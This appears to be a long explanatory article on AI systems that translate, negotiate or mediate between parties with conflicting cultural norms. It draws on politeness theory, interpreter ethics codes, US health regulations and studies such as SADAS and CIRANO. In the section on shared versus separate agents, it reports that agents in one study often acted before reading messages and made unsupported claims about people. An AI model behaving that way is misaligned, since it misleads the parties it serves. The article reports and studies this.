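# AI intermediaries between parties who hold conflicting cultural norms

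## What an intermediary does and what it means for norms to conflict

An AI intermediary is an AI system through which two parties communicate, bargain or settle a dispute. A party is a person or group whose words or interests the system conveys. Many workplaces already use language models this way, mostly to translate emails, chat messages and documents. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes the models' word-for-word accuracy as near-perfect. Cultural differences are harder for the models to handle. Two parties who understand every word may still hold different norms, which are shared expectations about what people in a given situation must, may or must not do.

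Suppose an American employee is late with a report and writes to her Japanese department head: "I need two more days. Please confirm." Many American managers would find this message ordinary. Tenzer and colleagues describe Japanese subordinates as showing deference through indirectness, honorific forms and frequent apologies, so the department head may find it abrupt. This is a conflict between politeness norms, which govern how people speak to each other.

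Suppose a doctor has found cancer in an elderly woman who does not speak his language. Her son asks the hospital's translation system to leave out the diagnosis, because in his family relatives bear such news on the patient's behalf. The doctor believes she should hear it herself. The two men hold different disclosure norms, which govern who may learn what.

A third pair, a supplier and a buyer, have signed a one-year contract at a fixed price. The supplier's costs rise by a fifth, and he asks for more money. He sees the contract as the start of a relationship in which each side helps the other through a bad year, while the buyer sees it as the complete list of what they owe each other. The two hold different obligation norms, which are expectations about what one person owes another.

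How a system should handle the supplier's request depends on its job. A translator carries messages between the two parties and leaves the bargaining to them, so it should make sure the buyer recognises the request as an appeal to the relationship, not a threat to break the contract. A negotiator acts for one party, its principal, whose instructions it must follow. If the buyer is the principal, the system may use what it knows about the supplier's norm to look for a concession the buyer can easily make, such as a longer order at the old price. A mediator serves both parties and helps them find terms that each accepts. These jobs overlap in practice. For example, a translation app that offers one side a more persuasive wording has started to negotiate. Human interpreters also distinguish roles within the translator's job, ranging from only passing on the message to speaking up for a party's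 needs.

### When norms conflict and when people misunderstand each other

Two parties' norms conflict in a situation when there is no available act, including silence and delay, that both parties' norms permit. Anything anyone does then breaks at least one party's norms, even if the parties understand each other perfectly. This definition is narrower than the common one, since people often use "cultural conflict" for any friction between people from different places, but it is more useful to an intermediary.

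On this definition a conflict belongs to a situation and not to a pair of cultures. Two sets of norms can differ almost everywhere and still share one act, and one is enough. It also follows that a conflict can end without either party changing its mind, if somebody adds to F an act that both already permit. The hospital case shows how:

| Act | Son's norm | Doctor's norm |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient the diagnosis outright | forbids | permits |
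| Tell the son alone | permits | forbids |
| Tell nobody until the next appointment | permits | forbids |
| Ask the patient how much she wants to know, and whom the doctor should tell | permits | permits |

If we consider only the first three acts, the norms do conflict. The fourth act ends the conflict, at least for the moment. If the woman answers that her son should deal with everything, the doctor's norm permits "tell the son alone" because she has consented. If she answers that she wants to know, the doctor is back at the first row and the son may still object. Somebody must then decide whose norm to follow, and that decision needs its own rules.

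The definition simplifies, since real norms come in degrees and people forgive small breaches, but it does separate conflicts from misunderstandings, which would end if each party knew what the other meant. Tenzer and colleagues give a clear example of a misunderstanding. An American asks, "Will the report be ready by 5 p.m.?" and a Japanese colleague who has doubts replies with a phrase that translates literally as "It is possible". The American hears a yes and plans around it, and the deadline passes. No norm prevented a better outcome. The colleague meant to signal hesitation and the American wanted to know about it, so a translation such as "It might be possible, but I'm not sure about five" would have served both. A rough test is to explain to each party what the other meant and see whether the trouble remains. That explanation would resolve the American's case, but the son may understand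 the doctor's reasons completely and still object.

Some apparent conflicts disappear when an intermediary enters. Leech and Larina, in *Politeness*, compare English and Russian invitations. An English host may tell the guest not to worry if she has other plans, so that she can comfortably refuse. To a Russian, the same words can suggest that the host does not really want her to come, and a warm Russian invitation presses the guest to accept. Face to face, the host has to choose one wording. A translator can let the host write the tentative version and give the guest an insistent one, without changing the date, the place or the guest's freedom to decline. In terms of the definition, the intermediary has enlarged F, because the text sent and the text received no longer need the same form.

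That works for politeness norms because they concern form. It doesn't help the woman in the hospital, who either learns the diagnosis or does not. The supplier and the buyer could add a clause letting them renegotiate the price if costs change by more than an agreed amount, which might satisfy both. But the clause would be a new promise that they have to make themselves.

### Face and the weight of a request

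Most research on politeness across languages starts from *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987), which tries to explain why speakers of very different languages soften their words in such similar ways. Its central concept is face, the public self-image that a person wants others to respect. Negative face is the desire to act freely and not be imposed on, and positive face is the desire for approval. An utterance that puts either at risk, such as a request, refusal or criticism, is a face-threatening act. Even thanks can count, since the speaker acknowledges a debt. Speakers can perform the act bluntly, soften its wording, which linguists call mitigation, or avoid it.

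Mitigation also has two forms. "I love what you've done here, could we build on it?" attends to positive face, and "I'm sorry to trouble you, but would you possibly have time?" attends to negative face. Language models seem to favour the second. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked 156 people and three models to write feedback on performances such as a piano piece, and found that the models hedged and kept their distance even where people built rapport. Evaluators still preferred the models' text in 66% of trials, but they were judging feedback addressed to someone else, and newer models have since replaced the three in the study. If newer models share this tendency, it would do less harm in the email to the department head than in the Russian invitation.

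Brown and Levinson proposed that the amount of mitigation a speaker chooses depends on the weight of the act, which they wrote as a sum:

W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

D is the social distance between speaker S and hearer H, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition as that culture ranks it. The table below scores each term from 1 to 5 for the employee's request for two more days, using illustrative values rather than measured ones. The last two columns show the same request made to a colleague of equal rank.

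| | Culture A, to a superior | Culture B, to a superior | Culture A, to an equal | Culture B, to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Power of the hearer | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Imposition | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **Weight** | **6** | **11** | **5** | **7** |

An employee from culture A softens her email enough for a weight of 6, but her reader in culture B expects enough softening for a weight of 11. Between equals, the gap shrinks from 5 points to 2. So "people in culture B are more polite" would be a poor instruction for a translator, which would do better to know who is writing to whom. A translator can also soften too much. Leech and Larina point out that "Could I possibly interrupt?" can come across as cold sarcasm when said to one's own family.

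The formula is more useful as a checklist than for making calculations. Song (2017), in *The Brown and Levinson theory revisited*, tested it on people with American, East Asian and Latin American backgrounds and found no statistically significant effect of the size of the imposition, one of its three terms. A survey of Japanese students, described below, suggests that the size of the imposition does have an effect.

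### The objection that the theory assumes a Western individual

Two Japanese linguists, Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide, argued in the late 1980s that Brown and Levinson had mistaken a Western idea of the person for a universal one. Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, sets out their case in detail before arguing against it. Matsumoto held that Japanese people see themselves first as members of groups and networks, and that negative face, the want to protect one's own territory, is "alien" to them. Her best evidence is the sentence "Today is Saturday," which threatens nobody. A Japanese speaker can end it with *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, depending on the relation between speaker and hearer. If politeness exists to repair threats to face, it is hard to see what these endings repair. Ide called the principle behind them discernment (*wakimae*), conformity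 to the forms that rank and setting require. She contrasted it with volition, the strategic softening that Brown and Levinson describe.

Pizziconi accepts that Japanese speakers mark politeness even where there is no threat, and that the original theory neglected this. She rejects the further claim that Japanese speakers lack the concerns the theory describes. They too soften criticism, for instance by turning "you are overexcited" into a question. In her view, cultures differ in what counts as a gain or loss of face and in how openly people must attend to it, but politeness devices work in similar ways. Leech and Larina similarly treat group-centred and individual-centred politeness as positions on a scale. They also note that Brown and Levinson expected the application of their principles to vary between and within cultures.

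In *Applicability of Brown and Levinson's Politeness Theory to a Non-Western Culture*, Kiyama and colleagues tested this dispute by asking 110 Japanese students whether they would agree or disagree with another person in imagined situations. In one situation, a coworker had left a window open and rain had ruined an expensive chair. The situation and the other person's attitude to it predicted the answers better than age, familiarity or gender did, whereas the situation should have mattered little if fixed relationships governed Japanese facework. However, the students could only choose to agree, disagree or not respond, so the survey did not test the use of honorific endings, which Matsumoto's argument depends on.

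Both sides seem right about something an intermediary needs. The employee's email calls for strategic softening, much as Brown and Levinson would predict. But a system translating even "Today is Saturday" into Japanese has to choose an ending that fits the relationship between speaker and listener, which the English sentence doesn't indicate. The system has to get that information from somewhere else or guess.

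### High and low context, and the trouble with national averages

A common way to guess is by country. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall proposed in 1976 that cultures differ in how much people must put into words. In low-context communication the words carry most of the meaning, and in high-context communication the listener fills in much of it from the relationship and the setting. The reply "It is possible" is high-context. Hall meant the idea to cover individuals and groups as well as whole cultures, but Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon note in their review *Beyond Culture or Beyond Control?* (2011) that country classifications have become attached to it. The evidence for such claims is thin. Peter Cardon reviewed the business-communication literature in 2008 and found that researchers had tested few of the propositions built on Hall's idea, and that the tests often failed to support them,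 especially on directness.

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede used surveys of IBM employees in many countries to calculate national scores on a handful of dimensions, including individualism and power distance, which is roughly how far people accept unequal power. Brendan McSweeney, a management scholar, attacked this evidence in 2002. Hofstede (2002) replied in *Dimensions do not exist* that most of the complaints fell under three older ones: surveys are a poor way to measure culture, one company cannot represent a nation, and the data were out of date. He answered that he had measured differences between matched groups, and that a single company works well for this. He added that 362 managers from about 30 countries and unrelated organisations had shown the same major differences, and that by 2001 the scores had more than 400 significant correlations with outside data. He also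 called the dimensions constructs that should be dropped when they stop predicting behaviour.

That is a reasonable defence of the scores as descriptions of nations, but an intermediary deals with one department head. Inferring her expectations from Japan's average would be an ecological fallacy. McSweeney (2013), in *Fashion founded on a flaw*, illustrates the fallacy with a hung jury, which is indecisive as a whole because its members are very decisive and disagree. McSweeney also retells the story of a chairman of Daimler-Chrysler who would not appoint a Japanese manager to a plant in India on the grounds that "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" do not go together, although most of the workers were Muslims. Hofstede himself warned against inferring individual traits from national scores, and he and his co-author Michael Minkov called his dimensions meaningless as descriptions of individuals.

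Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. If country accounts for the other 20%, knowing a person's country reduces the typical error in guessing their values by about 11%, because the remaining standard deviation is √0.8, or about 89%, of the original. In Hofstede's own survey answers, nationality accounted for only 4.2% of the variance, so knowing it would reduce the error by about 2%.

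Suppose two countries of equal size have scores that follow bell curves of equal width, and country accounts for 20% of the variance. A random person from the country with the lower average will then score higher than a random person from the other country roughly a quarter of the time. If country accounts for only 4.2% of the variance, this happens nearly two times in five.

An instruction to write "for a Japanese colleague" gives a model only a national average, with no information about the colleague herself. Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes than of countries, but descriptions of those cultures are averages too. Before the first message arrives, a model can still use an average to decide what to ask, such as whether the department head expects a formal apology with a late report. Once she has written a few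 emails, they are probably better evidence of what she expects than her nationality is.

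## Agreeing the role before the conversation starts

Before an intermediary uses what it knows about the department head, somebody has to decide what it may do with that knowledge. Human interpreters, especially those in hospitals, have argued about this for decades, and they usually distinguish three roles. A conduit passes on what each person says without adding or omitting anything. A cultural broker also explains cultural differences that one side may not know about. An advocate speaks up for a party's needs, including those the party has not mentioned.

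Suppose the doctor in the cancer case asks the woman about her "goals of care", a phrase with no close equivalent in some languages. A conduit would translate it as closely as possible and wait for her answer. A broker would warn the doctor that the phrase may mean little to her and suggest that he explain it. An advocate who thought she looked frightened might ask him to continue another day, even though she had not asked for this.

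Bhalla, Iltis and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting in healthcare*, reviewed what researchers and practitioners have written about the ethics of trained medical interpreters. They searched two databases in April 2024, added professional websites and a journal issue of interpreters' stories, and included 112 publications. Of these, 101 discuss the conduit role, 58 the broker and 53 the advocate, so at least 50 must discuss more than one. The counts measure how often writers bring up a role, not how often interpreters play it or whether patients do better when they do. The review covered only publications in English and, as is usual for this kind of review, did not grade the quality of the evidence.

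### What the interpreters' codes require

Court codes come closest to treating the interpreter as a pure conduit. The standards for interpreters in US federal courts, for example, require a complete and accurate rendering without alterations, omissions, additions or explanation. This matters because a witness's rudeness or hesitation may be evidence, and a jury that heard a tidied version would be judging the interpreter's words rather than the witness's.

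The main American code for hospital interpreters allows them a larger role. *A National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care* (2004), from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), asks them to convey "the content and spirit of the original message" in its cultural context. They still may not soften the message. NCIHC's commentary on the code tells them not to leave out offensive remarks, partly because a patient's language may be a symptom. The clause on cultural context also requires interpreters to alert both parties when an unstated assumption may be causing trouble, and to help them uncover it.

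Federal health regulations contain a third version. Under *Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a qualified interpreter for a patient with limited English must work "without changes, omissions, or additions," preserve the speaker's tone, and follow generally accepted ethics principles.

| | US federal courts | NCIHC code | eCFR definition |
|---|---|---|---|
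| Rendering | Complete, with no changes | Complete, including spirit and cultural meaning | Complete, with the same tone and emotional level |
| Explaining a cultural difference | No | Yes, to both parties | Not mentioned |
| Giving advice | No | No | Must be impartial |
| Speaking up for a party | No | Only if health, well-being or dignity is at risk and milder steps have failed | Not mentioned |
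| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes, within the treating team, with exceptions for serious harm | Yes |

The regulation seems to require interpreters to act as conduits, but it also refers to professional ethics that allow them to act as brokers. An interpreter can satisfy both by giving the full translation first and then explaining in her own voice, so that everyone knows who is speaking. An AI intermediary can do the same by putting its explanations in a separate, labelled message. If it mixes an explanation into the translation, the recipient cannot tell which words came from the sender.

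A short list of principles leaves a lot undecided, as NCIHC found when it wrote the code. It tested a draft in focus groups in nine places, then sent a revised version to about 2,500 people, of whom 500 replied. They agreed strongly on the principles but disagreed about the commentary on how to apply them, so NCIHC published the principles alone and moved the explanations to a companion document. A system instructed only to "be accurate and impartial" has the same problem. It also needs instructions for situations such as a doctor saying something tactless.

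NCIHC is revising the code, and its *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* has eleven principles instead of nine. The draft keeps advocacy as a principle, and its new headings include "Effective Communication" and "Equitable Practice". Impartiality no longer has its own heading, though another heading may cover it. As of July 2026, NCIHC had collected comments but had not finished the final version, so the 2004 code is still the better guide.

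A common European view instead treats interpreting and intercultural mediation as separate professions. The interpreter stays close to the conduit role, while someone with different training explains customs and helps the parties deal with each other. Mediation in this sense need not involve a dispute. Patients can see this division when the interpreter and the mediator are both in the room. A single AI system can switch between the two jobs within a sentence, so it has to tell the parties when it does.

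### Why the roles collide and who gets to choose

Bhalla and colleagues trace the tension to the interpreter's dual goal of exchanging information accurately and making sure that both sides are heard and understood. The same words usually achieve both, but the review includes a case where they did not. A medical resident met an elderly man with severe scoliosis, jumped up with a great smile and exclaimed that this was the worst case he had ever seen. The interpreter introduced herself and asked the resident how he would like her to interpret that, since he had seemed very excited. He paused, then asked her to say that he was very happy to meet the patient, and she did.

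The interpreter failed by the standards of a court code, because the patient never received the remark. But NCIHC's commentary comes close to recommending what she did. It allows an interpreter to warn a speaker that a remark could offend by accident, remind him that she has to convey everything, and let him rephrase it. Her question was probably the best option available, but the patient had seen the resident's excitement and never learned the reason for it. An intermediary that lets speakers rephrase their remarks should therefore tell both parties in advance that it does this.

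Several people claim the right to choose the role. Doctors may feel that an interpreter who explains a patient's culture is challenging their control of the consultation, and interpreters who go beyond the conduit role risk discipline or dismissal. Some interpreters think that only one role is ethical, while others move between roles and complain that nobody tells them when to switch. Patients have the most at stake, but Bhalla and colleagues found very little about what they prefer. It is therefore unclear whether institutions that insist on a conduit are giving patients what they want.

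The organisation that deploys an AI intermediary usually chooses its role in the brief, the instructions and background the system receives before it starts. The parties may never see this brief. It would be better to describe the role to both of them and ask whether they accept it. If they disagree, the narrower role is the safer default, because a wider one includes acts that one of them has not agreed to. For example, if the doctor wants only his words passed on and the patient would like help with unfamiliar customs, the system can translate his words exactly and answer her questions in separate messages labelled as its own. It should not start speaking for her just because it guesses that she would like it to.

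This default does favour whoever already knows how the institution works. A patient who has never heard of second opinions gains little from a perfect translation if nobody in the consultation mentions them. But an advocate has to judge what a person needs without being told, and a system that has only a transcript and a brief is poorly placed to do that. NCIHC reserves advocacy for serious risks even when the interpreter is a trained professional in the same room. An AI system that suspects such a risk should usually bring in a human who can talk to the patient.

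### Which duties carry over to an AI system

An interpreter's duties to render everything accurately and to admit mistakes apply easily to an AI intermediary. NCIHC notes that the interpreter is usually the only person present who understands both languages, so she has to monitor her own work and correct any serious error. An AI intermediary is in the same position, and its errors may be even harder to notice because a wrong translation can be as fluent as a right one.

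Competence is harder to establish, because an AI system may not recognise when it cannot do the job properly. A human interpreter in that position should tell the parties and withdraw. For an AI system, somebody has to set the limits beforehand by testing it in each pair of languages and each kind of conversation. Tenzer and colleagues describe near-perfect accuracy in office translation, but that doesn't show that a model can explain chemotherapy in a language with little written text. In its slides on AI interpreting, the SAFE-AI Task Force (2024), an American group that promotes fair and ethical AI in interpreting, recommends finding out which language pairs a system handles well and where it still needs human oversight. A hospital could use the findings to list approved uses and have the system decline anything else.

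Confidentiality changes more when the interpreter is an AI. NCIHC lets an interpreter share what she learns only within the treating team, the people in one facility who are responsible for the patient's care. If the patient moves to another hospital, the interpreter needs explicit permission to tell the new team anything. A company that runs an AI model is not part of any treating team, but its servers may store the whole consultation. If the system remembers earlier sessions, it could also bring facts from the first hospital into the second without anyone deciding that it should. A deployment that follows the interpreter's rule would keep separate records for each institution and give the operator's staff access only for stated reasons, such as investigating a fault.

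The same problem arises at work. The employee with the late report might type an angry message and then delete it. If her company pays for the translation tool and stores drafts, her department head may be able to read what she decided not to send, which a human interpreter would not have heard.

The parties also need to know what they can tell the intermediary in confidence. Interpreters report that patients confide in them in the waiting room and ask them not to tell the doctor. NCIHC advises interpreters to explain early that they will interpret everything said in front of the doctor. If a patient reveals something that bears on her safety, the interpreter should first encourage her to disclose it herself. An AI intermediary should give the same warning before anyone confides in it.

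AI systems have no equivalent to a human interpreter's risk of losing a job or a certificate. An operator can retrain or withdraw a model, but that does little for a patient who received the wrong dosage instructions last week. She needs a person or company that must answer her complaint. The CoSET (2024) coalition, which works on technology for sign language users and is a partner of the task force, lists "accountability by companies" for errors and harms among its principles for AI interpreting. The parties should therefore know, before the conversation starts, who is responsible for the system and how to reach them.

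### The guidance and law on AI interpreting

The SAFE-AI Task Force (2024) released its guidance on the safe and ethical use of AI in interpreting in June 2024, after a year of surveys, studies and consultation. The principles it shares with CoSET also include the user's autonomy and openness about the AI's quality. In August 2025 the task force (2025) added the first part of a planned three-part toolkit, which helps organisations decide when to use AI, when to combine it with humans and when to leave a conversation to a qualified interpreter. This guidance is voluntary. AUSIT (2025), the Australian professional body for translators and interpreters, likewise wants providers to disclose when they are using AI, so that people can choose.

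US hospitals also face a binding rule. Under eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, which is section 92.201 of the health regulations, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, technical or non-literal language

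A cancer diagnosis would meet at least the second condition, and a letter about treatment options would probably meet all of them.

The review requirement fits written text better than conversation. The regulations define machine translation as text-based, sometimes with audio input or output, and a reviewer who approved every sentence of a live consultation would in effect be the interpreter. Hospitals have a separate duty for conversations. They must offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs interpretation, though the patient may decline. The definition of a qualified interpreter does not mention AI, but it requires proven proficiency and adherence to interpreter ethics, so a hospital would be taking a risk if it assumed that software qualifies.

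The regulation also limits when the hospital may rely on the son to interpret for his mother. Outside an emergency, she must ask for this herself, in private, with a qualified interpreter present and her son out of the room. He must agree, the hospital must document the arrangement, and relying on him must be appropriate in the circumstances. Language services must also protect the patient's "independent decision-making ability". These rules prevent her son from becoming her only source of information without her consent, but they don't settle whether she should hear the diagnosis.

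HHS, the US health department, put the rule into effect in July 2024, and the review requirement was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the wider 2024 rule in October 2025, but those parts concerned sex discrimination, not language, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. The department has since stopped using unequal effects as a test of discrimination under Title VI, an older civil rights law, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). This change may matter more than the court ruling because it may weaken the broader legal case for language services, but it does not remove the human review, which Section 92.201 requires separately.

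### One shared intermediary or one for each party

The parties also have to decide whether to share an intermediary or bring one each. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared these arrangements in tasks where several users shared a resource, such as a clinic's calendar, a computing budget or a group food order. Either a single AI agent served everybody, or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. On average across the scenarios, the separate agents did worse for the group in all four settings.

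Many of the failures were mundane. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order. But that agent had it in view at the moment of ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases, because it often went ahead before reading its messages. The separate agents also made things up. In more than half of the runs with two Claude models, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. (Claude Opus 5, one of those two models, identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its judgments against those of humans.)

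Better rules helped a good deal. The researchers repeated failed runs, this time blocking the agent from ordering until it had read its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73.1% of these runs honoured the request, compared with 45.5% when the runs were repeated unchanged. In the clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of the same model's separate agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The single agent did not receive those instructions, so the comparison somewhat favours the teams. Still, separate agents can evidently work well with a good procedure.

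It is uncertain how much of this applies to two parties from different cultures. The users competed for money, time and computing power, and did not disagree about manners, secrets or obligations. Each group had at least four users, and the scores mostly measured how well the group did. The supplier and the buyer both want a deal, but each also wants better terms than the other. The most useful finding for them is probably that a second agent adds another place where a message can get lost or change meaning.

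The main argument for separate agents is that the parties may have secrets. Suppose the supplier can survive on a price rise of 8% but hopes for 20%. If he tells a shared system about the 8%, it holds information worth a lot to the buyer. Even if the system never repeats the figure, it may propose a rise of 9%. The buyer may then guess where the number came from, and the supplier may wonder whether he would have got more by keeping his limit to himself. A shared system therefore suits translation, which doesn't require either side's limits. For bargaining, each side has good reason to want its own agent. Mediation falls in between, since a mediator may need to hear both limits and must then have firm rules about using them.

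The supplier and the buyer could also combine the two arrangements, with a private adviser for each and one shared translator between them. A single system would then translate every sentence, and both sides could check the same record. Given the result on unread messages, neither adviser should commit its side to anything until it has read everything the other side has sent.

An agent that works for one side still has duties to the other. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, says a model should treat requests from people other than its principals as information, not orders, but should still treat those people with honesty and care. Under this approach, the buyer's negotiator may refuse to help the supplier get a higher price, but it may not lie to him about the contract.

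### An opening statement

Suppose the supplier and the buyer choose a shared translator for their first call about the price. It could send both of them this statement beforehand, each in their own language:

> I am an AI translation system. The buyer's company pays for me, but in this conversation I work for both of you. I will not advise either of you about the price. I will pass on everything you say to each other. I may change greetings, forms of address and sentence structure so that you sound as polite in the other language as you do in your own, but I will not change facts, numbers, dates, promises, refusals or warnings. I will interrupt if I do not understand you, if I notice I have made a mistake, or if you seem to have misunderstood each other. Whatever I explain to one of you, I will explain to both, except that if a remark might offend by accident, I will first ask the speaker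 whether to pass it on as it is or rephrase it. I keep a transcript for 30 days, and you can both read it. The company that runs me can open it only to investigate a fault or a complaint. Please do not tell me anything you want to keep from the other side. The name and phone number of the person responsible for this service are at the top of this page. You can ask for a human interpreter at any time. Would you like to change anything here?

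The statement mentions who pays because the supplier would have reason to distrust the system if he found out later. It should include the promise about storage only if the operator has set the system up to keep it. The final question invites changes because people may say yes to a simple "Do you agree?" out of politeness. For the same reason, each party should answer without seeing the other's reply. The system can phrase the statement more or less formally for each of them, but both versions must contain the same commitments.

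In the hospital, the statement would go to the patient herself and begin by offering a qualified interpreter. It would say that only the people treating her may learn what she says, and ask whether she wants to include her son or anyone else. Bhalla and colleagues report that interpreters often want to introduce themselves and explain their role, but doctors who are short of time press them to skip it. Sending the statement before the appointment would help with this problem too.

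## Noticing a conflict and deciding whether to interrupt

An intermediary that has promised to interrupt when the parties misunderstand each other must first notice the misunderstanding. Bhalla and colleagues describe a patient who asks no questions and nods at everything, but whose body language suggests that he is lost. He may agree with the doctor, think it rude to question her, or have understood nothing. An interpreter acting as a conduit would stay silent, but a cultural broker might suspect deference and step in so that the patient gets a better explanation and a chance to ask questions. An AI system that receives only text has less evidence to work with, because it gets short answers such as "Yes, doctor" without the body language.

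### What a nod can mean

Suppose the doctor is explaining an operation and needs the man's consent. "Do you understand?" is a poor question because he can nod at that too. Instead, she could say she wants to check how well she has explained things, and ask him to describe in his own words what the operation involves and what might happen without it. Then she could ask how he would like to make the decision.

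| His answer | What it suggests | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| He describes the operation correctly and says he wants it | Agreement | Nothing, so the doctor can carry on |
| He gets it wrong or cannot describe it | Misunderstanding | A better explanation, then the same question again |
| He describes it correctly but says such decisions are for doctors | Deference, and perhaps a conflict of norms | Asking whether he wants to follow her advice or finds it hard to refuse |

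The clinician should first check that the patient understands, because a deferential patient may be confused and too polite to admit it. If he understands everything and still won't say what he wants, he and the clinician may hold different norms about who decides.

Even then, some act may satisfy both norms. A man who knows the alternatives and chooses to follow the doctor's advice has probably met her norm as well as his own. Another man, who doesn't want the operation but thinks it wrong to refuse a doctor to her face, might be willing to tell a nurse.

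Interpreters' standards make a similar distinction. The California Healthcare Interpreting Association (CHIA, 2018) calls an interpreter who watches for confusing words and concepts a "message clarifier", and it treats "cultural clarifier" as a separate role. In the draft revision of its code, NCIHC suggests that before intervening, interpreters ask themselves whether the parties could resolve the problem if the interpreting continued. Here they probably couldn't, because the doctor takes each nod as a yes and the patient will not correct her.

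### SADAS and rewriting without asking

Hua, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SADAS*, describe an early system that both looks for trouble and tries to fix it. An English speaker wearing a mixed-reality headset talks to a Mandarin speaker, and neither knows the other's language. Software transcribes and translates each turn, then checks it against Chinese norms. Suppose the buyer tells a Chinese supplier, "Your new price makes no sense." The system would handle the sentence in five steps:

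1. Classify the norm. The software assigns the sentence to one of seven categories according to what the speaker is trying to do, or to "other". This sentence is a criticism.
2. Detect a violation. It judges whether the sentence breaks the norm for that category.
3. Rate the impact. A violation has high impact if it is likely to upset the listener, damage the relationship or end the negotiation.
4. Propose a rewrite, such as "Could you help me understand how you arrived at the new price?"
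5. Justify the rewrite by explaining the norm behind it, for example that open criticism could make the supplier lose face.

When the system rates the impact as low, it sends the rewrite without asking. When it rates the impact as high, it shows the original, the rewrite and the justification to the speaker, who then chooses.

In tests on dialogues written by people, about 81% of the violations the detector reported were real (precision 0.812), and it found about 68% of the real ones (recall 0.681). These violations breach the listener's norms but are not necessarily conflicts, since the buyer may be just as happy with the politer question.

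Hua and colleagues then had participants role-play 40 dialogues of about 30 turns each. The system flagged 25 low-impact and 117 high-impact violations, roughly one every eight turns. Speakers chose the rewrite in 56 of the 117 high-impact cases, about 48%, and sent the plain translation in the other 61. Their instructions were to choose a rewrite only if it was more appropriate and kept the original meaning, so each rejection suggests that the rewrite was no more appropriate or changed the meaning.

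No speaker checked the low-impact rewrites. If they failed as often as the high-impact ones, about 13 of the 25 reached the listener with a changed meaning or no gain in politeness. The true number could be lower, because high-impact sentences probably needed bigger changes, which leave more room for mistakes. Speakers may also have been wrong to refuse some rewrites, since an English speaker is not the best judge of what a Chinese listener finds appropriate. Hua and colleagues did not report the listeners' opinions. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the rewrites, and a current model would probably do better. But a refusal can also mean that the original sentence was fine, in which case even a well-written replacement is unnecessary.

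SADAS decides whether to ask based on how offensive the original is, but it should also consider how much the rewrite changes the meaning. Suppose someone turns down dinner with "I can't come on Friday," and the system changes this to "I'll try to come on Friday." The original was only slightly rude, but the change is serious because the host will set a place for a guest who isn't coming. It would be safer to ask about any rewrite that goes beyond what the parties agreed to in the opening statement.

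Asking does take time. When Hua and colleagues ran the models on local machines, SADAS took 1.5 seconds on average for a turn with no rewrite and 6.7 seconds for one with a low-impact rewrite. A high-impact flag would take longer still, because the speaker has to read two sentences and an explanation before choosing, and faster models won't shorten that reading time.

### CIRANO and warnings that only one side sees

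The US military has funded much of this research through its research agency, DARPA. When DARPA (2021) announced its Computational Cultural Understanding programme, the programme's manager wanted software that could offer help "when miscommunications seem imminent". According to the programme page, DARPA's *CCU*, the technology should serve the American operator and perform about as well as human interpreters, who use their cultural knowledge as they translate. NIST's *DARPA Computational Cultural Understanding (CCU) Program* (2026) describes work on both discovering norms and assisting live conversations, with six rounds of evaluation over two 18-month phases.

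One product of the programme is CIRANO, which adds cultural warnings to an interpretation system that US special operations forces use when they have no human interpreter. Schendel and Kerlin (2026), in *An Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tool for Real-Time Intercultural Competence Instruction*, report on a pilot of a phone version at the Defense Language Institute in Washington. CIRANO uses word choice, tone and volume to detect some emotions and breaches of norms. It transcribes what a person says but waits for a signal before interpreting it, so an English speaker who sees a warning can rephrase the sentence before the other person hears it. It sometimes suggests a wording but, unlike SADAS, never replaces a sentence by itself.

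In March 2025, 19 students of Mandarin and four native-speaking teachers tried it in role-plays of about ten minutes. Some students had to persuade a teacher to change her feedback, and others had to turn down a friend's invitation without harming the friendship. The students spoke English, partly so that their limited Mandarin would not hinder them. Afterwards, 80% said they had adjusted their approach because of the suggestions, and 68% said the cues had helped them understand Chinese norms.

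These figures are encouraging, but they reflect the opinions of a small group of language students, who had reason to enjoy a lesson about Chinese culture. Schendel and Kerlin had no comparison group without the warnings and did not measure whether the conversations went better. Some participants were rude on purpose to see what would trigger a warning. Students also found the warnings formulaic and sometimes confusing, because CIRANO did not show what had triggered them or how to fix the problem. Everyone spent much of the conversation looking at a phone, which can itself be rude, and only 37% of students said the tool made them more aware of non-verbal cues.

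Only the English speaker's phone showed the warnings, including those about the other person's anger or tiredness. The teachers saw a transcript and a translation. This suits a tool for an operator in the field, but between a supplier and a buyer it would amount to coaching one side. Schendel and Kerlin recommend giving both users equal access to all the cues, but for teaching, where both people can learn from a mistake. The recommendation needs some adjusting for an intermediary that serves two parties. If the supplier's screen showed that the buyer had nearly insulted him, the warning would do the damage it was meant to prevent. Each party could instead receive private warnings about their own drafts, under the same rules, while both see any general explanation of a custom. Testing would have to show whether the two then get equally good help.

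### How far to trust a warning

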